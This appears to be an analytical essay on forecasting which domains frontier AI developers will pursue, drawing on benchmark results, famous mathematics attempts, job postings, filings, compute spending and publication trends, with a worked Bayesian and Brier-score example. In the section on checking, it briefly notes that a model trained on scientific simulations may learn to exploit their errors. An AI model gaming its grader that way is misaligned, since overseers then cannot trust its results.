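The last three scores come from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), which also reports that Astra solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

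The rise was real, but some of the jump from 38% to 83% probably comes from better marking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026 and 7 that it removed, together 38% of the original 50. If all of these errors had caused the grader to reject right answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original version. Even a very careful benchmark with machine-checkable answers can mark answers wrongly, and people noticed the extent of the problem in this one only when models became good enough to expose the errors.

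OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't seem to explain the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, but five of the eight that GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the unseen problems and 25% of those OpenAI had, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 scored above 90%, and Anthropic doesn't own any of the problems.

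OpenAI's decision to work on mathematics mostly led to FrontierMath rather than resulting from it. OpenAI had already trained o1 on maths when FrontierMath appeared, and it paid for a harder test because existing ones no longer separated the best models. A benchmark that a developer commissions is thus better evidence of what the developer has already chosen than of what it will choose next. FrontierMath may well have become a target for rivals, because they don't want to look weak on a famous test, but the scores can't show how much of Anthropic's progress came from aiming at it.

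### Why developers took on famous mathematical problems

In 2026 AI companies went beyond test questions and tried to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Their reasons could include the ability to check proofs by machine, prestige, and the value of mathematics for training models in general.

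OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the company chose its problem. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It had just started training a very strong internal model, so it tried the model on all the open Millennium problems, including Yang–Mills theory, which is about making part of particle physics mathematically rigorous. It also tried the model on a few other important problems.

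OpenAI also gave the model some easier problems, including one about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down, was the most promising of the big problems, and moved agents to it from the others. About 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found that the equations can break down.

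OpenAI started with a list of famous math problems and put more compute on the one where it saw early progress, without a committee spending months studying which problem would be most useful. A forecaster could have named most of the problems on that list in advance.

Rivalry explains the timing of OpenAI's attempt well. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." The effort cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI doesn't plan to claim the $1 million prize, so the prize money can't have been the motive. The rumour of a rival's success seems to have made the problem more attractive, unlike in the simple example of two developers sharing a fixed reward. OpenAI said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI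 progress, which is compatible with wanting credit for that progress.

At Anthropic, individual employees seem to have made the choice. In August 2026 a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that would tell mathematicians a lot about how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and then made a second attempt in which it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of certain points lie where they all would if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

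In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. He wrote that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on this problem. If a company employs mathematicians and gives them strong models, some of them will try the problems that made them want to be mathematicians, whatever the company's strategy.

Machine checking mattered, though probably more for convincing people than for finding the proofs. OpenAI says its agents had already found the Navier–Stokes solution before the proof was written in Lean and checked, which took another 17 hours. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports finishing four separate machine checks the day after the announcement and finding no errors.

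Human checking is much slower than checking in Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians were still working through a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, needed thirty experts for two days to mark five systems' answers to ten problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Without Lean, a company that announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have waited years for mathematicians to accept it.

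General training value is the weakest explanation for the attempts on famous problems. OpenAI called its effort an evaluation, and running a model on a problem doesn't train the model. The case for maths as training material has also weakened, since people who build RL tasks think maths training transfers less well than other kinds. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. This small gap is a bit more evidence for the contingent view of AI abilities. Training value probably explains much better why developers made their models good at maths.

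OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a well-known question about the shape of four-dimensional spaces, also fits prestige better than money as a motive, because there is no Millennium Prize for solving it.

These attempts were cheap compared with the years of work that made the models good at mathematics. Even if the Navier–Stokes effort had cost $10 million, that would be about 0.05% of OpenAI's projected research compute for the year. A developer with a model that is strong in a domain can try every famous problem in that domain. For a famous problem with a machine-checkable answer, q is close to 1, and the forecast depends almost entirely on s.

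Forecasters still got s badly wrong. According to Williams, a panel of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

Companies announce successes far more often than failures, which can make checkable problems look easier than they are. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems that can be checked in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. OpenAI spent thousands of times more than $300 on Navier–Stokes, so the result is weak evidence about what a determined company could do. But it does show that a problem can be easy to check and still hard to solve.

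### Checking, demand and success

AI tools may also push scientists outside these companies towards problems that are easy to measure. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million research papers. According to Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, scientists in this study who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations, but the range of topics that scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63% with the adoption of AI, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

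Bisht and colleagues say the narrowing occurs because AI methods need data and a numerical score. That is plausible, but scientists in data-rich fields were also the most likely to adopt AI, and productive scientists may have adopted it first. The narrowing is also fairly small. If the effect is real, it could apply to AI developers too, because their researchers now use AI for much of their work and may drift towards problems their agents can score.

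Developers also work on problems that are hard to grade when customers want help with them. OpenAI introduced the benchmark MentalHealthBench in September 2026, although people often disagree about how best to answer someone in distress. The company's biggest project, an automated AI researcher, requires judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and nobody can check that judgement in seconds. When a domain is valuable enough, developers seem to pursue it even if the work is hard to check, though more slowly.

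Developers can also make a domain easier to check. Wei points out that work done in advance can make a slow check quick, since an answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark and good tests do the same for code. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 did this with their own research. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a good grader would cost than whether one exists.

For office software the cost is a few million dollars. It can be much higher for experimental science, because some of the checking has to happen in a laboratory. Bisht and colleagues give the example of materials research, where a calculation takes hours but only estimates whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result. Bisht and colleagues suggest using scientific simulations as graders, but a model trained on a simulation may learn to exploit its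 errors.

Ease of checking could also explain what AI succeeds at without explaining what developers choose. Suppose developers try 100 easily checked problems and 100 that are hard to check, with no preference between them, and succeed on half of the first group and 5% of the second. About 91% of their successes (50 of 55) would be on easily checked problems, and an outsider who saw only the successes might wrongly conclude that developers strongly prefer such problems.

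Lists of solved problems are therefore poor evidence about q. Spending on RL environments is better evidence, because developers buy environments before they know whether training will work. Interviewees describe labs as looking for tasks they can measure, which suggests that developers prefer to buy environments for checkable work. But the interviewees also describe labs moving money away from maths, the easiest domain to check. Records of attempts would be better evidence still. OpenAI's October release of mathematical results (706 by Williams's count) included statistics on how many problems the company had attempted, which most announcements leave out.

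## Public signs of what a developer is working on

Most developers don't publish lists of what they have attempted, so forecasters have to look for public signs of their projects. A project needs staff, data and chips, and a company can rarely get these without posting job ads, signing contracts or talking to investors. A sign is more useful if it appears long before a release, is expensive to fake, and points to one domain.

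### Job postings

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research roles made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

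These shares don't show that the companies were giving up research to focus on selling. If a company goes from 300 openings, 20% of them in research, to 700 openings, 10% in research, its research share halves but its research openings rise from 60 to 70. Growth in sales roles is better evidence of where a company expects its revenue to come from. For example, both companies were hiring an engineer to build add-ons for financial services, and OpenAI had three roles for its health products.

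Openings for specialised technical roles are more useful for predicting which domains a developer will work in. OpenAI had 21 openings for its work on chips, 15 for a consumer device and 7 in robotics. DeepMind had 9 in robotics, and Denain and Hutcheson inferred from the job descriptions that it was building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Anthropic had no chip roles and seemed to be concentrating on improving its existing products.

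OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its listings, which implies a total of about 700. Its robotics roles were therefore about 1% of listings. But its chip, device and robotics roles together came to 43, nearly as many as its research roles, which were 7% of listings, or roughly 50. These categories may overlap.

Job descriptions can be specific. OpenAI wanted a camera software engineer for a battery-powered portable device and a researcher to run AI models on the device. It was also hiring two people in Singapore for hardware and operations, a possible sign of manufacturing.

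Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings describe the people a company wants to hire, so a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One listing can lead to ten hires, one or none, so the difference between DeepMind's 9 robotics roles and OpenAI's 7 means nothing. It is also hard to tell whether a role will extend an existing product or start a new one. Denain and Hutcheson conclude that postings are most informative when they show that a company is moving in a new direction.

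Hiring takes time, and new employees need time to produce anything, so a job posting probably appears six months to two years before a related release. In March Anthropic was advertising for people to oversee data-centre design and negotiate leases, and about half a year later, around the end of September, it began signing commitments for its own data centres. Plans can also change before anything is released, as when OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in November.

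A company would gain little from posting a misleading job ad, even though the ad would cost almost nothing, and it would have to turn away real applicants. Concealment is a bigger problem. Companies can recruit through personal contacts, move existing staff onto a new project, or advertise under a title as vague as "Research Engineer". Some work never appears in a company's own ads because the company pays outsiders to do it. xAI had 27 openings for people to label and produce training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had none. Denain and Hutcheson note that other labs also rely on large-scale human labelling, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly.

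In June, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) did a similar analysis for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba had robotics roles, but only ByteDance and Alibaba had roles in AI hardware or wearables. Wu and colleagues think big platform companies do more work in these areas because they already have suppliers for physical products and can take more risk, while startups have to concentrate on software.

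Wu and colleagues also compared some of the postings with financial reports. Most of Z.ai's sales and marketing openings involved selling to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax advertised mostly marketing roles, and about 70% of its revenue came from products for individual consumers. The comparison helps check that postings reflect what a company does, but it covers how the companies make money rather than what they research. It also uses past revenue, so it doesn't test whether postings predict anything.

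The absence of a posting is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues found no MiniMax job ads for coding work, yet MiniMax had marketed its M2 model largely for coding and agents the year before. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so a missing domain may just mean the company wasn't hiring for it that month.

Job postings also show that a developer is working on something, but not how much effort it puts in. One ByteDance ad called for expertise in Nvidia's software, while another gave priority to people who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. ByteDance was clearly interested in both, but the ads can't show how it divided its computing between them.

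A single count of job postings in March or June can't show when a company first became interested in a domain. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which is listed in its *Leading AI companies*. A forecaster can use the archive to find the first robotics ad either company posted, or to notice when a group of ads disappears.

### Stated goals

OpenAI's automated researcher is the best-documented research goal of any frontier developer. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that Altman announced the goal during a livestream in October 2025. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and called these goals the "core thrust of our research program". Outsiders had 11 months' notice of the first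 goal and 29 months' notice of the second.

The announcement was very good evidence of what OpenAI would pursue, since the company then reorganised around the goal. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The company wouldn't spend that much if it were only pretending to automate research.

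The announcement is weaker evidence about success, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result. In September 2026 it declared the intern goal met "according to our measurements". Its definition included tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the longest tasks in its published figures would take a person four to eight hours. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of that length had needed at least one human intervention. Even in October, agents succeeded at only about a third of tasks that long. OpenAI's definition only requires that the system "can" do the work under human direction, so the claim may well be true, but a stricter judge could have said that OpenAI missed the goal.

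OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A forecaster who wants to judge whether OpenAI meets its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 should write down now what would count as one, because OpenAI may choose a convenient definition later.

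A stated goal can also hide disagreement about whether to pursue it quickly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki called in his own post for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI said that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something it should pursue. A developer can easily announce a date in a livestream and later postpone it if the people responsible change their minds.

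Some goals commit a company to more than others. Altman's "code red" of December 2025 didn't stop OpenAI from starting new projects. The goal of building an automated researcher had dates, a rough definition and several teams working on it. These are only two cases, but a goal backed by a deadline and a reorganisation probably deserves much more weight than a slogan.

### Buying companies and data

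Acquisitions are expensive, which makes them hard to fake. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The purchase showed that OpenAI was moving into devices well before the 15 device job openings that Denain and Hutcheson counted ten months later.

A developer may buy a company to reach its customers rather than to do research in its field. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that, after selling shares to the public, Anthropic could go on an "acquisition spree" to put Claude into the software that businesses already use and keep other models out. If Anthropic bought an accounting software company mainly for its customers, a forecaster might wrongly conclude that it was starting a push on accounting. A developer that buys a small research team with no customers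 probably wants the research, while one that buys a company with thousands of customers and few researchers probably wants the distribution.

Purchases of training data and RL environments are a more direct sign of what a developer will train its models to do. Developers buy them before training, probably a few months to a year before a release. These deals are usually private, so outsiders learn about them from journalists, suppliers raising money and job ads. In March, Anthropic was hiring for an Environment Scaling team, which builds environments and manages suppliers, and a Universes team, which builds realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI was hiring researchers for a Synthetic RL team, whose methods include self-play, where a model practises against itself.

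Those ads show that both companies were investing in RL but reveal hardly anything about the domains. News of a single purchase is weak evidence too, because environments are cheap for a developer. Suppliers also have a reason to exaggerate how much the leading labs want their products, especially when raising money. Several suppliers moving into the same new field at once would be better evidence.

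### Securities filings and compute spending

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. A company that misleads investors in an S-1 risks lawsuits and prosecution, so outright falsehoods are unlikely. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is a preliminary version, with a notice that its contents are incomplete and may change. Private companies also don't have to file anything like this until they prepare to sell shares, and the financial results then cover quarters that have already ended.

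Readers have to separate plans from legal boilerplate. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety in Anthropic's S-1 prospectus, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). Listing a risk is easy and helps protect a company if someone sues later, so a risk factor is very weak evidence that the company is working on what it describes.

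Developers can also have an incentive to play down what they are doing. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic wanted to seem as much like a normal company as possible and played down the dangers of its technology. If he is right, its statements about how much it depends on AI improving AI are stronger evidence of its plans, because they are an odd thing to tell cautious investors.

The longest lead times in the filing are for compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports commitments of $542–567 billion. Contracts worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027, and the rest start between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Adding the $125.2 billion of data-centre leases and the SpaceX deals of up to $120.5 billion to Forlini's total gives about $790–810 billion, so the two estimates may cover different commitments.

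Outsiders sometimes first learn about a developer's computing deals from the other parties involved. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a roughly $36 billion loan that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging so that a separate company could buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The arrangement was reportedly meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, so someone reading only Anthropic's accounts might have missed its size.

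Large compute contracts would be extremely hard to fake, but they reveal almost nothing about which domains a developer is working on, because the same chips can train a coding model, a video model or a robot controller. Total compute is still useful for judging how many domains a developer has the resources to pursue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

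Estimating how a company divides its compute is much harder. Epoch AI tried for MiniMax because the company had published enough about its finances. It estimated that training Hailuo 02, a video model, cost about $18 million, with a 90% range of $5–51 million, and used about 40% of the compute for MiniMax's final training runs in 2025. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue that year, and Epoch AI notes that spending on training a model tends to track its commercial importance.

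Even a perfect estimate of this kind would miss most research. Excluding Hailuo, final training runs used only about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, similar to the share at OpenAI. The rest goes to work such as experiments and models that are never released, which is where a new research effort would start.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind's total compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because the company disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch AI calculated about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

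OpenAI's charts show how its RL compute moved between classes of model in August 2026, after it restricted work on Astra. Outsiders rarely see how a developer allocates compute, but a forecaster would need a breakdown by domain, and these charts break it down by model.

### Benchmark tables in model releases

When developers release a model, they usually publish a table of benchmark scores. The table shows which domains the company measures and wants customers to notice. Changes in which benchmarks are included may be more useful for prediction than the scores. If a developer adds a robotics benchmark to a table that used to cover only coding and mathematics, it has at least started to care how its models compare in robotics.

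Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so they can leave out those on which they do badly. They have less control over the scores because outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. A good score may also come from work on other domains, so it doesn't show that the developer targeted the domain being tested.

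High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Fable and Astra had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees.

A developer publishes a release table after finishing the work that produced the scores, so the table gives no advance notice of that work. It can also be well behind the developer's current work. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports concern inside both companies about models that the public hasn't seen. If companies hold back their strongest models, a release table describes an earlier stage of their work.

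This lag could grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. Interviewees also mentioned pressures towards openness, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Some suggested that companies might sell a weaker version while using the full one themselves, in which case the table would describe the weaker model instead of the one the company uses.

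### Publications and secrecy

Papers used to be a good way to find out what AI companies were working on. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and competitors built on it. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that researchers see this as a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology and nobody paid for it. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company that discloses a technical advance often gets little in return.

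Two studies found a modest decline in industry's share of AI papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author had fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen by 14% since 2020. "Industry" covers thousands of companies, though, so the fall could be much larger at the few frontier developers than these averages show.

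Xu also describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. The study counted papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, but only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

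This probably exaggerates the secrecy. Many of those employees sell or run products, and the study left out blog posts and technical reports, which companies increasingly use instead of journals. OpenAI, for example, announced its Navier–Stokes result and its research intern on its own website. But companies choose what to cover in their blog posts and how much detail to give, without reviewers who can ask for more.

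Companies disclose less about their best models than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The Information reported in June 2026 that Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski was urging academics to publish more openly because frontier companies were publishing less.

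Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over outside evaluators' reports. Evaluators are among the few outsiders who get to test unreleased models, so without that control their reports could have been one of the better public signs of what a developer is working on.

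Nobody knows what share of their research the frontier developers withhold, because that would require a list of the unpublished work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) similarly argues that outsiders can hardly detect selective publication without internal records.

Published papers are also a skewed sample. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the papers companies still publish may essentially be academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, a forecaster who counts papers would learn more about what researchers are allowed to publish than about what the company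 considers most important.

Someone who relies on a developer's past papers can also be slow to notice that the developer has broken up the team that wrote them. DeepMind published its work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, but it has since broken up the AlphaFold team in a change of strategy, according to a Financial Times story linked on the blog Roughly Daily.

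### Ranking the signs

The table ranks each sign by how early outsiders can see it and by how reliably it shows which domain a developer is working on. "Data" means the rank is based at least partly on dates or comparisons in published sources, and "judgement" means it is based on the reasoning above. Most of the reliability ranks are judgements because there seems to be no public record of how often each sign has proved correct. Compute spending ranks last for reliability only because it doesn't show which domain the compute is for.

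| Sign | Lead time (1 = longest) | Basis for lead time | Reliability (1 = best) | Basis for reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 4 (six months to two years) | Judgement, plus one case | 1 | Data on how Chinese companies make money; judgement on research |
| Acquisitions | 3 (a year or more) | Judgement, plus one case | 2 | Judgement |
| Data and RL environment purchases | 5 (a few months to a year) | Judgement | 3 | Judgement |
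| Stated goals | 2 (11 and 29 months) | Data, from one company | 4 | Judgement, from two cases |
| Securities filings, apart from compute contracts | 6 (little, since most figures describe the past) | Judgement | 5 | Judgement |
| Benchmark tables | 8 (none, and sometimes a lag) | Data on unreleased models | 6 | Judgement |
| Publications | 7 (usually none) | Judgement | 7 | Data on falling disclosure; judgement on the rank |
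| Compute contracts and spending | 1 (up to five years) | Data, from Anthropic's contract dates | 8 | Judgement |

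## Making the forecast and scoring it

Job ads, contracts and stated goals don't give a probability on their own, and hiring pages are easy to overinterpret. A fixed procedure helps because the forecaster can later find out which step went wrong.

1. Write a question that someone can later answer with a yes or a no.
2. Set a base rate from similar cases.
3. Adjust it for what the domain is worth and how easy its answers are to check.
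4. Update on the public signs.
5. Combine the result with the chance of success to get a capability forecast.
6. Record the forecast, with its date and reasons.
7. Score it when the answer is in.

### Writing the question

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, contains good and bad examples of questions. One question is in what year an AI will solve one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. This is easy to settle because a proof is public and mathematicians can check it, though the list gives the question one star out of three for importance. Another is whether a leading lab will use an AI-invented learning algorithm in a training run at least ten times larger than GPT-4's, which only people inside the company could answer. The compilers sorted their questions by whether a forecasting tournament could use them, and conceded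 that the boundary was "fairly arbitrary".

Definitions can change the answer too. The list counts a company as a "leading lab" if it has recently done a training run using at least a hundredth as much compute as the largest ever. If a forecaster used this definition for a question about whether any leading lab will pursue a domain, dozens more companies would count and the probability would go up, even though no company had changed its plans.

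Start dates are just as ambiguous. Shao reports that OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and announced a partnership with the startup Figure. In *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*, Rumage (2026) dates the restart to January 2025, when OpenAI advertised its first robotics hardware roles. Both dates are reasonable, but a question asking whether OpenAI would return to robotics by the end of 2024 would resolve yes under Shao's date and no under Rumage's. The question should name an event, such as the first hardware job ad.

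Deciding whether a company has made a push is partly a matter of judgement, since people can disagree about what counts as sustained or large. For the Open Philanthropy list, a panel called a "resolution council" gives its best estimate in hard cases. Forecasters can do the same with little effort by naming two or three people in advance, not including themselves, and telling them which evidence to accept.

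### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will start a push on veterinary medicine by December 31, 2027, about a year from now.

To get a base rate from similar domains, the forecaster lists specialised professional fields that none of the three developers was working on at the start of some past year, then counts how many got a push during that year. If there were 20 such fields and 2 got a push, the base rate is 10%. This is only a rough starting point, because a count this small could easily have been 1 or 4, and it misses secret projects.

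What a base rate implies for each company depends on whether the companies decide independently. If each of the three developers had a 3.5% chance of starting a push and they decided independently, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.965³, or about 10%. If they always made the same decision, it would be 3.5%.

The forecaster next adjusts for value and checkability. Veterinary diagnoses are fairly easy to check, because laboratory tests and later outcomes confirm many of them, but the market is small compared with human medicine. The forecaster might multiply the odds by 1.5 for checkability and by 0.7 for value, a combined factor of 1.05, which leaves the estimate at about 10%. If the 20 comparison fields were already small and easy to check, the forecaster should skip this step to avoid counting the same facts twice.

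Updating a forecast on new signs is easiest with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears when a push is coming than when one isn't. Suppose a developer advertises eight jobs for people with veterinary training. If ads like that appear before 40% of pushes and in 10% of cases without one, the ratio is 4. Multiplying 0.11 by 4 gives odds of 0.44, which is a probability of 0.44/1.44, or 31%.

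Then a news site reports that the same developer is planning a product for vets. Taken alone, a report like this has a ratio of 3. If it is independent of the job ads, the odds rise to 1.33 and the probability to 57%. But the reporter may have relied mostly on the job ads, in which case the article adds little. The ratio should then be how much more likely the article is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given that the ads already exist. If that ratio is 1.5, the odds are 0.67 and the probability is 40%.

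Signs about frontier developers often share a source, because one leak or hiring page can lead to ten articles. A forecaster who multiplies ten likelihood ratios of 3 will be almost certain of something that rests on a single fact. Before counting a new sign, it helps to ask whether it would have appeared even if the earlier sign had been a mistake. An article that quotes an employee might pass this test, but one that cites the careers page doesn't.

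The absence of a sign is also evidence. If job ads appear before 40% of pushes and in 10% of other cases, they are absent before 60% of pushes and in 90% of other cases. The likelihood ratio for finding no ads is therefore 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, which lowers a 10% forecast to about 7%. Most forecasters probably forget this step, since people rarely write about job ads that a company didn't post.

The forecaster can now put q, the chance of a push, into the capability formula, q·s + (1 − q)·r. Suppose the question is whether AI will, by the end of 2028, diagnose sick animals from clinic records and scans as well as a good vet does, and that only a push starting by the end of 2027 would be in time. Suppose also that s, the chance of success with a push, is 0.6, and that r, the chance without one, is 0.3, because models that are good at human medicine would probably learn a fair amount about treating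 animals too.

| Signs counted | Combined ratio | Chance of a push (q) | Chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 33% |
| Job ads | 4 | 31% | 39% |
| Job ads, and an article that largely repeats them | 6 | 40% | 42% |
| Job ads, and an independent article | 12 | 57% | 47% |

The difference between 40% and 57% matters a lot to someone forecasting the company's plans, but it moves the capability forecast by only 5 points. If r were 0.05, as it might be for a physical skill, the same difference would move the forecast by about 9 points. The forecaster can use this to decide how much effort to spend finding out where the article came from.

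The likelihood ratios are the least certain part of the calculation. Nobody seems to have published how often a group of job ads comes before a push and how often it leads to nothing, so the ratio of 4 is a judgement, even though it looks like a measurement. Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings should eventually let someone work out real ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic. Until then, it makes sense to try ratios of 2 and 8 too, which give 18% and 47% with the job ads alone.

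### Recording and scoring

A useful record contains the exact question, the date, the probability, the signs with their ratios, and separate values for q, s and r. The separate values matter because a capability forecast can be right by accident. For example, a forecaster might be sure that a developer would push on veterinary medicine and think that models had no chance of learning it through spillover. If models then learned it without any push, the capability forecast would score well even though both beliefs were wrong.

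The separate values also take different lengths of time to test. The forecaster can score q at the end of 2027, but the capability question stays open for another year. The panel can judge s only when a push happens, so if q is around 10%, fifty such forecasts will produce only about five tests of s.

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

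(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster then averages over all the questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible score is 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

In the veterinary example, a forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the push happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. A forecast of 57% scores 0.18 and 0.32 in the same two cases. One question can't show which forecast was better, because the 57% forecast would get the better score after a push even if the article only repeated the job ads.

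Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 40%, reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, where lower is better. Reporting 57% to sound more decisive gives 0.27, and reporting 10% to sound sceptical gives 0.33.

Scores only mean something next to a baseline. If a tenth of the questions turn out yes, someone who answers 10% to every one of them without looking at any evidence will score 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. That looks excellent beside 0.25, but it involves no skill at all. Forecasters often express skill as

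1 − (own score / baseline score)

so a forecaster who scored 0.07 on those questions would have a skill of about 0.22. For problem choice, a sensible baseline is that every developer stays in its current domains and starts nothing new. A method that can't beat this isn't worth the trouble.

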